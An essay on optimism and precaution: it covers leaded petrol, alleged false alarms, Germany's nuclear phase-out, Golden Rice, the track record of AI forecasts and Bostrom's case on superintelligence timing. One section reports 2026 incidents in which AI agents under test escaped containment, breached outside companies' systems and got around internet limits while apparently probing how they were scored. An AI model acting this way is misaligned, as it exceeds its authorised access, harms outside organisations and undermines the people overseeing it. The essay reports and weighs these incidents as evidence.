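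Lisa Bortolotti, a philosopher who has worked with Jefferson on unrealistic optimism, gives more credit to optimistic beliefs. She has argued that such beliefs can help people succeed when they sustain a sense of agency, which is people's belief that they are capable and that their goals are worthwhile and achievable. But much of that sense of agency is compatible with an accurate forecast. For example, a woman starting a charity may believe that she is competent and that the work matters, while also believing that most new charities fail.

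Research on how students think about intelligence offers some support for separating belief in one's agency from forecasts of success. McKay and Dennett describe work by Carol Dweck and colleagues in which students who learned that intelligence can grow improved more than students who got similar extra help without that lesson. Their new belief was about what effort can do, which is different from predicting high marks. The effect is probably modest. A large American trial published in 2019 found that a short lesson of this kind raised lower-achieving students' grades by about a tenth of a grade point on average.

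The case for making an effort also depends more on how much the effort would improve the chance of success than on how high that chance is. A campaign that would raise the chance of a treaty from 5% to 10% is worth as much as one that would raise it from 80% to 85%, even though the first campaign should expect to fail and the second to succeed. Campaigners can therefore have good reason to work for a treaty without believing that it is likely.

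It is less certain whether people can keep going on those terms. In Gabriele Oettingen's experiments, people who pictured both a goal and the obstacles to it tended to give up when they thought their prospects were poor. Giving up is often sensible for a personal goal, since a student who drops a hopeless course can take a different one. It makes less sense for a danger that everyone shares, because someone who gives up on preventing a war will still have to live through it if it comes.

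## What have false alarms and missed warnings about past technologies cost?

How cautious people should be about a new technology depends partly on how much harm false alarms and missed warnings tend to do. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has compiled the best-known record of missed warnings in two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, published in 2001, had 14 case studies, including asbestos, benzene, overfishing and mad cow disease (Agriculture XPRT, *Late lessons from early warnings*). The editors asked when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do (European Environment Agency, *Twelve late lessons*). The second volume, published in January 2013, had 20 case studies, and IISD (2013) lists lead in petrol, mercury poisoning and climate change among them.

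### Seventy years of leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", a fault that wastes power. People had known since antiquity that lead is poisonous. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died after breathing the additive's fumes.

In May 1925, the US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded gasoline. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhausts would poison people so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. A man from the company that sold the additive called it an "apparent gift of God". A government committee then examined 252 drivers, garage workers and others, found no clear cases of poisoning, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It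 added that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked for more studies, but the government did not carry them out. For the next forty years, the industry paid for most of the research. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, held that critics had to demonstrate harm before anyone restricted the product.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In 1979 Herbert Needleman reported that children with a lot of lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than children with little. He later co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. American regulators began cutting the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after Henderson's warning. Algeria, the last country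 to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 points per person. Some of that lead came from paint and pipes, but most of the exposure rose and fell with the use of leaded petrol. Banning leaded petrol in 1926 would have done much less harm than the lead did. Ethanol, like lead, prevents engine knock, and General Motors had tested it, though it was more expensive and the company could not patent it.

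A missed warning should be measured by the harm that earlier action would have prevented, which is smaller than the total harm. The 2001 volume gives such an estimate for asbestos in the Netherlands. Banning it in 1965, when a link to the cancer mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, rather than in 1993 would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion in clean-up and compensation.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

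All the cases in the 2001 volume were missed warnings, so a reader could object that the editors had counted only one kind of mistake. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for such cases themselves.

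Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, many of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization or, if there were none, against national reviews and journal articles.

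To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. Their list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
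| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and new strains had always led to major epidemics before. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December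 officials knew of 107 cases and six deaths, and the disease was much more common among the vaccinated.

The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost about $224 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. The expected financial savings alone would have justified the programme if the chance of another such pandemic was above about 6%, assuming that vaccination would have prevented all of the losses. Hansen and Tickner say it is not obvious, even in hindsight, that Ford overreacted.

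In 1977 American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now think the mechanism responsible does not operate in people. In 1971 the US agriculture department had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in force, but it did not. For about two decades American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills bacteria in meat and makes fruit last longer.

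### How rare are false alarms?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. Among the cases on their list with a clear verdict on a regulated risk, 28 were real dangers and four were false alarms, so regulators were wrong one time in eight. This usefully corrects the books that supplied the cases, which treated acid rain and damage to the ozone layer as scares.

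But the definition makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can seldom show that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by their cancer risk, had listed only one as probably not carcinogenic. The 32 disputed cases could therefore include many false alarms. One of them, mobile phones, now seems closer to a false alarm, since a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between the phones and brain cancer.

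The definition also leaves out dangers that were real but much smaller than regulators feared, and alarms that frightened the public without leading to new regulation. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, vaccination among British two-year-olds fell to about 80% by 2004, and measles later returned. Hansen and Tickner do not count this episode because health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, but measles harms an unvaccinated child just as much whether a newspaper or a regulator raised the alarm.

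The researchers acknowledge that others might sort the cases differently. They also suggest that false alarms may be rare because regulators, who are slow and wary of lawsuits, act only on strong evidence. If so, the rate of false alarms would probably rise under a more cautious policy, and the past rate can't be used to predict how far.

Other researchers have found the largest costs in two of the cases that Hansen and Tickner excluded, nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

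### Replacing nuclear power after Fukushima

Hansen and Tickner rejected the claim that nuclear power was a false alarm because the critics who made it had considered only accidents and radiation leaks, ignoring radioactive waste and the high cost of building plants. Their own discussion omits the equally important harm done by the power stations that run in place of nuclear plants.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the ten closures up to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and electricity production, then used it to predict each power plant's hourly output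 with and without the closures. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because wind and solar power were also growing fast.

Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the electricity lost in Germany's nuclear phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at $12 billion a year, with more than 70% of it coming from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes an early abstract that gives 1,100 extra deaths a year. These figures imply nearly $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. The final version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

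Even the lowest figure, €3 billion a year, is hard to justify as insurance against accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at about €175 billion. Closing ten reactors would therefore be worthwhile only if they would otherwise have had at least a 1.7% chance each year of an accident that costly. By 2011 the world's reactors had operated for a combined 14,500 years or so, with two accidents on that scale, which suggests a chance of about 0.14% a year for ten reactors. On these rough numbers, the closures cost about twelve times what they were worth. This calculation leaves out the cost of storing waste, and an accident in a crowded part of Germany might be more expensive than Fukushima, but probably not twelve times as expensive.

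Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied a different harm in Japan, which also shut down its reactors. Imported fossil fuels made electricity more expensive, by as much as 38% in some regions. The researchers compared regions and found that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population. If the rest of the country was similar, the total was about 4,500. The government has attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident.

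The Japanese figure leaves out deaths from air pollution, and the German figure leaves out deaths among people who couldn't afford heating. High world fuel prices in those years may also have caused some of Japan's price rise. Both results depend on what replaced the reactors. If Germany had closed coal plants first and reactors later, it could have avoided most of the deaths from air pollution.

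The accident itself followed a missed warning. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences could withstand about 6 metres, and TEPCO had not raised them when a wave of about 14 metres hit. TEPCO's excessive optimism about nuclear power and the German government's excessive fear of it both led to deaths.

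### Golden Rice

Scientists genetically engineered Golden Rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Researchers had a prototype in 1999 and expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, but no country had approved the rice for growing when *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) was published. The paper estimates that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life over a decade in India alone.

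The estimate is in life years, not lives. If a young child's death counts as 60 lost life years, the total equals about 23,000 deaths, although some of the loss comes from blindness and illness. The Scientific American opinion piece *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used the estimate to argue that campaigners against the rice bear responsibility.

Wesseler and Zilberman also asked how large a hidden cost would have to be to explain the delay. In their model, a government knows the health benefits but fears an extra cost that may turn out to be real or imaginary. It can approve the rice now or wait to find out, without knowing how long that will take. Because children go blind in the meantime, waiting makes sense only if the feared cost is large. For India, it had to be at least $199 million a year. That figure covers anything that might deter a government,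 including protests and lost votes, so it doesn't show that officials thought the rice was that dangerous.

The main criticism is that the rice was not ready. In 2016 the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued that breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary rice, so farmers could not have been growing a good variety since 2002 even without opposition. The early rice also contained little beta-carotene. At the lowest content Wesseler and Zilberman report, 1.6 micrograms per gram, 100 grams of rice a day would give a toddler only about a seventh of the recommended vitamin A. Later lines contained up to 35 micrograms per gram, which is ample.

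Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) argued in *Golden Rice no progress to be seen do we still need it*, a reply to their critics, that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years. Supporters of the rice also argue that regulation slowed breeding because each field trial needed a permit. In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for growing, but a court halted cultivation in 2024.

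The estimate of 1.4 million is probably too high because it counts from a date before a good product existed. But even a tenth of it would equal more than 2,000 children's deaths, far more than Hansen and Tickner report for their four false alarms combined.

### Why the tally cannot settle the matter

Adding up such cases does not produce a fair score, because a successful precaution leaves little to count. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. NASA scientists later calculated that without such an agreement two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Someone who knew only that the catastrophe never happened might call the warning a false alarm, as some of Hansen and Tickner's sources did.

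In other cases even experts can't tell whether a warning was a false alarm. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might misread the new date. Few serious failures followed, even in countries that had done much less. Those countries may have had less to repair, or may have benefited from software that others had fixed.

Forgone benefits are also hard to see. Someone who gets food poisoning from chicken has no idea that irradiation might have prevented it, whereas a worker poisoned on the job may know what made him ill and can sue. Hansen and Tickner describe the costs of their four false alarms as mainly economic, but say that nobody has fully estimated the costs and benefits of food irradiation. They cite an estimate that food-borne disease costs the United States up to $5.3 billion a year, so the loss could be large.

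The worst missed warning, one about extinction, would leave nobody to record it. Suppose 100 civilisations each take ten gambles, and every gamble carries a 10% risk of extinction. About 35 survive, and historians in all 35 can truthfully report that every prediction of extinction was a false alarm. Survivors would find a clean record whether their ancestors had been safe or lucky, so it is much weaker evidence of safety than, say, a record with no bridge collapses.

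In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses two calculations about nuclear weapons. Before the first test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 their successors calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would have the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It had the force of 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. The unexpectedly large explosion spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. If the physicists had instead been wrong about the atmosphere igniting, nobody would have survived to compile a list of false alarms.

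### Who should have to prove their case?

Because nobody can reliably tally past false alarms and missed warnings, some thinkers have proposed general rules for deciding under uncertainty. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people should give more weight to a "prophecy of doom" than to a "prophecy of bliss". One of his reasons was that a large undertaking has many more ways to go wrong than to go right. Another was that technologies gather momentum, so people may be unable to correct a mistake once they notice it. He also held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. He thought a leader may risk everything to avoid a terrible evil, but not to improve a tolerable life.

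Many laws and treaties now include a milder rule, the precautionary principle. The version that governments adopted at Rio in 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames opposition to the principle on vested interests, and on scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. Both explanations fit the history of leaded petrol, but they don't fit the best-known objection, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes on logical grounds.

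Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions create risks of their own, so a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that had to avoid any possible serious harm could neither run nuclear reactors nor close them and burn coal instead. He thinks people fail to notice this because they focus on vivid dangers and overlook the others.

Wesseler and Zilberman cite a similar argument by Henk van den Belt, who compared the strong precautionary principle to Pascal's wager. Pascal reasoned that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to live as if God exists. But a jealous Odin might exist instead and punish those who worship God, and by the same reasoning, it would be rational not to worship God. Similarly, approving a new crop could conceivably cause a disaster, and banning it could conceivably cause a famine. The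 only way to choose is to ask how likely each is, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

This is a good objection to banning anything that might conceivably cause a disaster, and it applies to Jonas wherever holding back could also destroy humanity. But it does not show that caution is wrong when one option is clearly more dangerous. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophic risks, as long as people consider their cost and the new dangers they create.

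Max More, a philosopher who advocates using technology to enhance human beings, proposed an opposing rule in 2004, the proactionary principle. He starts from the premise that people should be free to innovate, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict innovation. They must count the benefits that would be lost to a restriction, compare the new technology's risks with those of existing ones, and give known dangers priority over hypothetical ones. Under these rules, Golden Rice would probably have reached farmers sooner, and Germany would have had to count the deaths from coal before closing its reactors.

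But Kehoe applied much the same burden of proof to leaded petrol, and his critics took about forty years to meet it. In reply, More could say that his principle also requires a fair comparison with the alternatives, and that ethanol would have done well in one. However, the lead industry controlled most of the research needed for that comparison. Regulators did eventually take the lead out of petrol, but they could do so only because it harmed people slowly enough to leave time to study the harm. Demanding proof of harm first is much more dangerous when the first proof might be a catastrophe.

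## Have optimists or pessimists about AI been closer to the truth so far?

Many people who expected great or terrible things from AI gave dates and probabilities, so some of their forecasts can now be checked. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but they often expected it to change work or run machines sooner than it has. The record on safety is shorter and harder to score.

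### Test scores and working life

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. By mid-2025 the institute could score some of the near-term questions. Three were about AI's results on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

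On average, superforecasters had put the probability of the results AI achieved at 9.7%, and experts had put it at 24.6%. Both groups were most surprised by the gold-medal standard, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Anyone who underestimates the general pace of AI will miss on all four results at once, so these are not independent mistakes. But in 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert on a newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

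Other forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. The scenario is optimistic only about capability, since the AI kills everyone in one of its two endings. When the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later said it was "more like 75%". If the whole scenario stretched in proportion, superintelligence would arrive in the spring of 2029 at the slower pace, or in late 2028 at the faster one. The forecasters graded their own work, but they had little reason to understate its accuracy. Their error was also much smaller than that of a forecaster who gave a 2% chance to something that happened.

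In spring 2023, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" around 2026. By July 2026, the expected date had moved to August 2028. The change may have less to do with AI than with the question's terms. A single system must do several things, including learning an old video game and passing a Turing test of the kind set by a contest that no longer takes place, so AI could become very capable before anyone arranges the test.

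Good test results have also led people to expect too much of AI at work. In early 2025, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 of their own tasks, randomly allowing AI tools on about half the tasks. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with them. Even afterwards, the programmers thought the tools had made them faster. METR's later data suggested that newer tools did save time, but a fair comparison was difficult because many programmers by then refused to work without AI.

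### Musk's dates for 2026

At Davos in January 2026, Musk made several predictions for that year. The table compares their wording in the World Economic Forum's transcript with what had happened by late November.

| Musk's forecast | What had happened by late November |
|---|---|
| Tesla's robotaxis will be "very, very widespread" in the US by the end of the year | They carried passengers in parts of eight cities, and elsewhere only with a supervising driver |
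| Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, will probably do more complex factory tasks by the end of the year | Production began in October, and the first robots were collecting training data |
| Europe will approve Tesla's supervised self-driving, "hopefully next month" | Drivers in nine EU countries were using it by October |
| SpaceX's Starship will "hopefully" prove fully reusable this year | SpaceX had recovered the upper stage from orbit once, but never both stages from one flight |
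| AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year | Musk said that superintelligence had arrived, and others disagreed |

The robotaxi forecast is the clearest miss. In *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Kothari lists Tesla's service areas as five cities in Texas, three in Florida, and the San Francisco Bay Area, where each car still has a supervising driver. The cars mostly avoid motorways and the more complex districts, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Tesla's fleets are small, while Waymo has more than 4,000 vehicles in over a dozen cities, according to UA.News' *Tesla to roll out Cybercab in Dallas next month*. Still, Tesla is improving quickly. It said its cars had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September, after eightfold growth in three months, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla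 Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026).

Optimus will probably miss its date too. The first robots will go to an internal training programme before Tesla gives them productive work, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Starship came closer. On 14 November, mechanical arms at the launch tower caught the upper stage after 22 hours in orbit, but the booster had failed to return to the pad the day before, and the heat shield is not yet fully reusable (Ya Libnan, *SpaceX Starship returns to landing pad from orbit*, 2026).

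Musk's forecast about superintelligence can't be scored because he never said what would count as fulfilling it. He declared it fulfilled on 22 November, two days after Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports the AI scientist Yann LeCun's reply that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do with about 20 hours of practice. If the proof is sound, AI has helped to solve a problem that had been open for more than 160 years, but a system can be better than any human at mathematics and still drive worse than a teenager.

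Musk tends to be right about the direction of change but wrong about the date. According to Quartz, he predicted in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road "next year for sure". Someone who has followed him long enough can correct for this by adding several years to his predictions about cars. But adding years to every AI forecast would be a mistake, because even the experts were too cautious on the mathematics questions.

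### Tests that did not stay contained

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Developers test how dangerous these agents are by running them in computer environments that are supposed to be sealed off from the outside world. In 2026, this isolation failed in several tests. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had believed were isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

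OpenAI had expected the agents to be cut off from the internet and from one another, but they were not. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations in tests going back to April. Harmful code from one model had run on 15 outside systems. Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. Later that month an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models.

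The reported harm was limited to break-ins and the work of cleaning up after them, with no reports of injuries. This is far less severe than the disasters that the most pessimistic forecasters describe. Optimists can also point out that configuration errors are ordinary engineering mistakes that companies can fix. But a safety plan is weak if it depends on nobody ever setting up a test wrongly, and the same kind of failure happened at two leading companies within a few months.

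METR concluded that the agents at Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. There was no sign that they hated people or planned to seize power. The incident was still a small example of what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, because they expect AI systems to pursue goals nobody chose, by means nobody authorised, rather than to hate people. So pessimists have a good claim to have been right about how agents would behave, while optimists have so far been right that the damage would be limited.

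A failure rate can't be calculated from a list of incidents without knowing how many tests stayed contained. The list also omits any escape that nobody noticed. OpenAI might have taken much longer to trace the July attack if Hugging Face had not spotted it.

### Harms that failed to appear

Some warnings about AI have so far looked like false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Before the elections of 2024, many commentators expected AI-generated fakes to deceive voters on a large scale. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in those elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought similar content to the deceptive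 half could have been made cheaply without AI.

A more serious fear is that chatbots will help untrained people to make biological weapons. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested part of this by giving 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other half only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%).

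So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The novices with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it.

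The result still counts against the idea that mid-2025 chatbots could turn any beginner into a competent virologist. But the trial did not include trained scientists or the stronger models of 2026, so it provides little evidence about either. By October 2026, nobody had published a comparable trial of these newer models.

Experts on biological threats also underestimated how soon AI would become capable. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected that to take until after 2030, but a model had already done it by the time the institute published the forecasts. To be consistent, the experts should then have raised their estimates of the risk fivefold. The laboratory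 trial gives them some reason to hesitate, because novices mostly failed at laboratory work even with AI that could answer hard questions about it.

### Why nobody can score a catastrophe probability yet

A forecast that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2100 cannot be checked for decades, and the years without a catastrophe so far provide very little evidence either way. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. The first would give four years without a catastrophe a probability of 96.1%, and the second would give them 99.96%. Four such years therefore favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.04. Reaching a factor of 20 would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

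Assuming that the risk of catastrophe is the same every year overstates what we can learn from the world's survival so far. Most people who fear a catastrophe think the danger will come with systems far more capable than today's, so they were as confident as the optimists that the world would survive until now.

The tournament let researchers check whether the people who forecast the near future best also agreed about the distant future. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. On the near-term questions that had come due by 2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy was unrelated to how worried they were about extinction.

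The superforecasters' larger errors about AI progress weaken one reason for their low estimate of extinction risk. Anyone who thought extinction unlikely because powerful AI was a long way off should now be more worried. But AI's performance in a mathematics contest isn't evidence about whether people will keep powerful AI under control, so it doesn't weaken the estimate of a superforecaster who expected them to.

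### Are the numbers too unreliable for governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these probabilities. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) considers how a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. An insurer can point to thousands of similar drivers, but there is no record of anything like human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with counts of smaller impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves forecasters' own judgements, which vary widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

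A good track record on other questions does not show that a forecaster is right about rare dangers, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize exaggerating them. One common method, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster says 1% when the true chance is one in a million, she has exaggerated the risk ten thousandfold, but this worsens her score by only about 0.0001 on average. Saying 60% when the true chance is 70% worsens it by 0.01 on average, a hundred times as much. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates the risk of extinction could therefore still outscore her rivals by being slightly better at predicting elections.

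Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. By their calculation, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell reliably which is better using the Brier score, and about a hundred million using the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a number near the top of her range.

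They suspect that selection also inflates the published figures. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The resulting bias can last indefinitely, because extinction forecasts can't be checked against repeated outcomes the way election forecasts can.

Their political argument is that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, much as Max More does, and they oppose restricting AI development.

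A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is small enough to ignore. A government that allows development to continue is also making a decision about the risk, even if it never estimates it. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves. They say that restrictions on AI are likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a claim about the probability of an event with no precedent. They also say that a figure of 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would comfortably call techno-optimist, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. By their own argument, no track record could show that such a number is right.

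This reply is strong, but it doesn't make the numbers reliable. A minister would be foolish to treat 3% and 0.38% as measurements and choose a policy that makes sense at only one of them, or to treat the lack of a good estimate as an estimate of zero. AI as Normal Technology recommends policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. The reader also wanted them to be worthwhile if the risk is high. A rule that companies must promptly report any test that escapes containment would probably meet both standards, since it would place little burden on companies and be useful even if AI only ever causes ordinary break-ins. A long halt to development would not, because its value depends heavily on the level of risk, which nobody can reliably estimate.

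### What the two sides disagree about

If optimists and pessimists differ only in what they value, no evidence would bring them together. To find the source of the dispute, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analyzed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many leading AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and two people checked the results for 30 speakers. The models then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and identified the "root" disagreements, those that did not depend on any other.

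| Subject of the root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Only about a ninth of the root disagreements over existential risk were about values. The guests mostly agreed that extinction would be terrible but disagreed about whether and how AI could cause it. Across all topics, the pessimists gave slightly longer arguments, averaging 5.85 premises to the optimists' 5.47.

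Guests on one podcast may not represent everyone with a view on AI, and language models may miss a difference in values that a speaker never mentions. Such misses might be especially common here, because guests can all call extinction terrible without saying how much risk of it they would accept for a cancer cure. But Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, in which experts with opposing views worked together for months, also found that the dispute was mainly about forecasts and causes.

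LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually, that countermeasures will keep up, and that many good systems will be available to counter a dangerous one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, argues that keeping it safe would require software that runs without a fault for a hundred years or more, and that people would get no second attempt after an existential disaster. They disagree about whether safety measures can keep pace with AI and whether people could recover from a failure.

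Yampolskiy could cite the incidents of 2026 because containment failed, and LeCun could cite them because the companies recovered. To learn more, researchers would have to track how often each new model escapes its test environment and how long its developer takes to notice. If both figures fall as models become more capable, that would support LeCun's view, but if they rise, the recoveries of 2026 would look more like luck.

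## How much risk of catastrophe would the benefits of advanced AI justify?

Two people who agree that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone can still disagree about whether to build it. One may be thinking of the cancer patients it could save, and the other of the generations who would never live. They would accept different levels of risk because they disagree about the size of the gain and the loss.

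The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the benefits would justify a very high risk of catastrophe. This surprised many readers, because he had spent much of his career warning about human extinction. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which may kill a patient who will soon die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

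The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. An impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability x of catastrophe, people would live another (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average. If nobody ever launches it, they would live another 40. Launching gives the higher average if x is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

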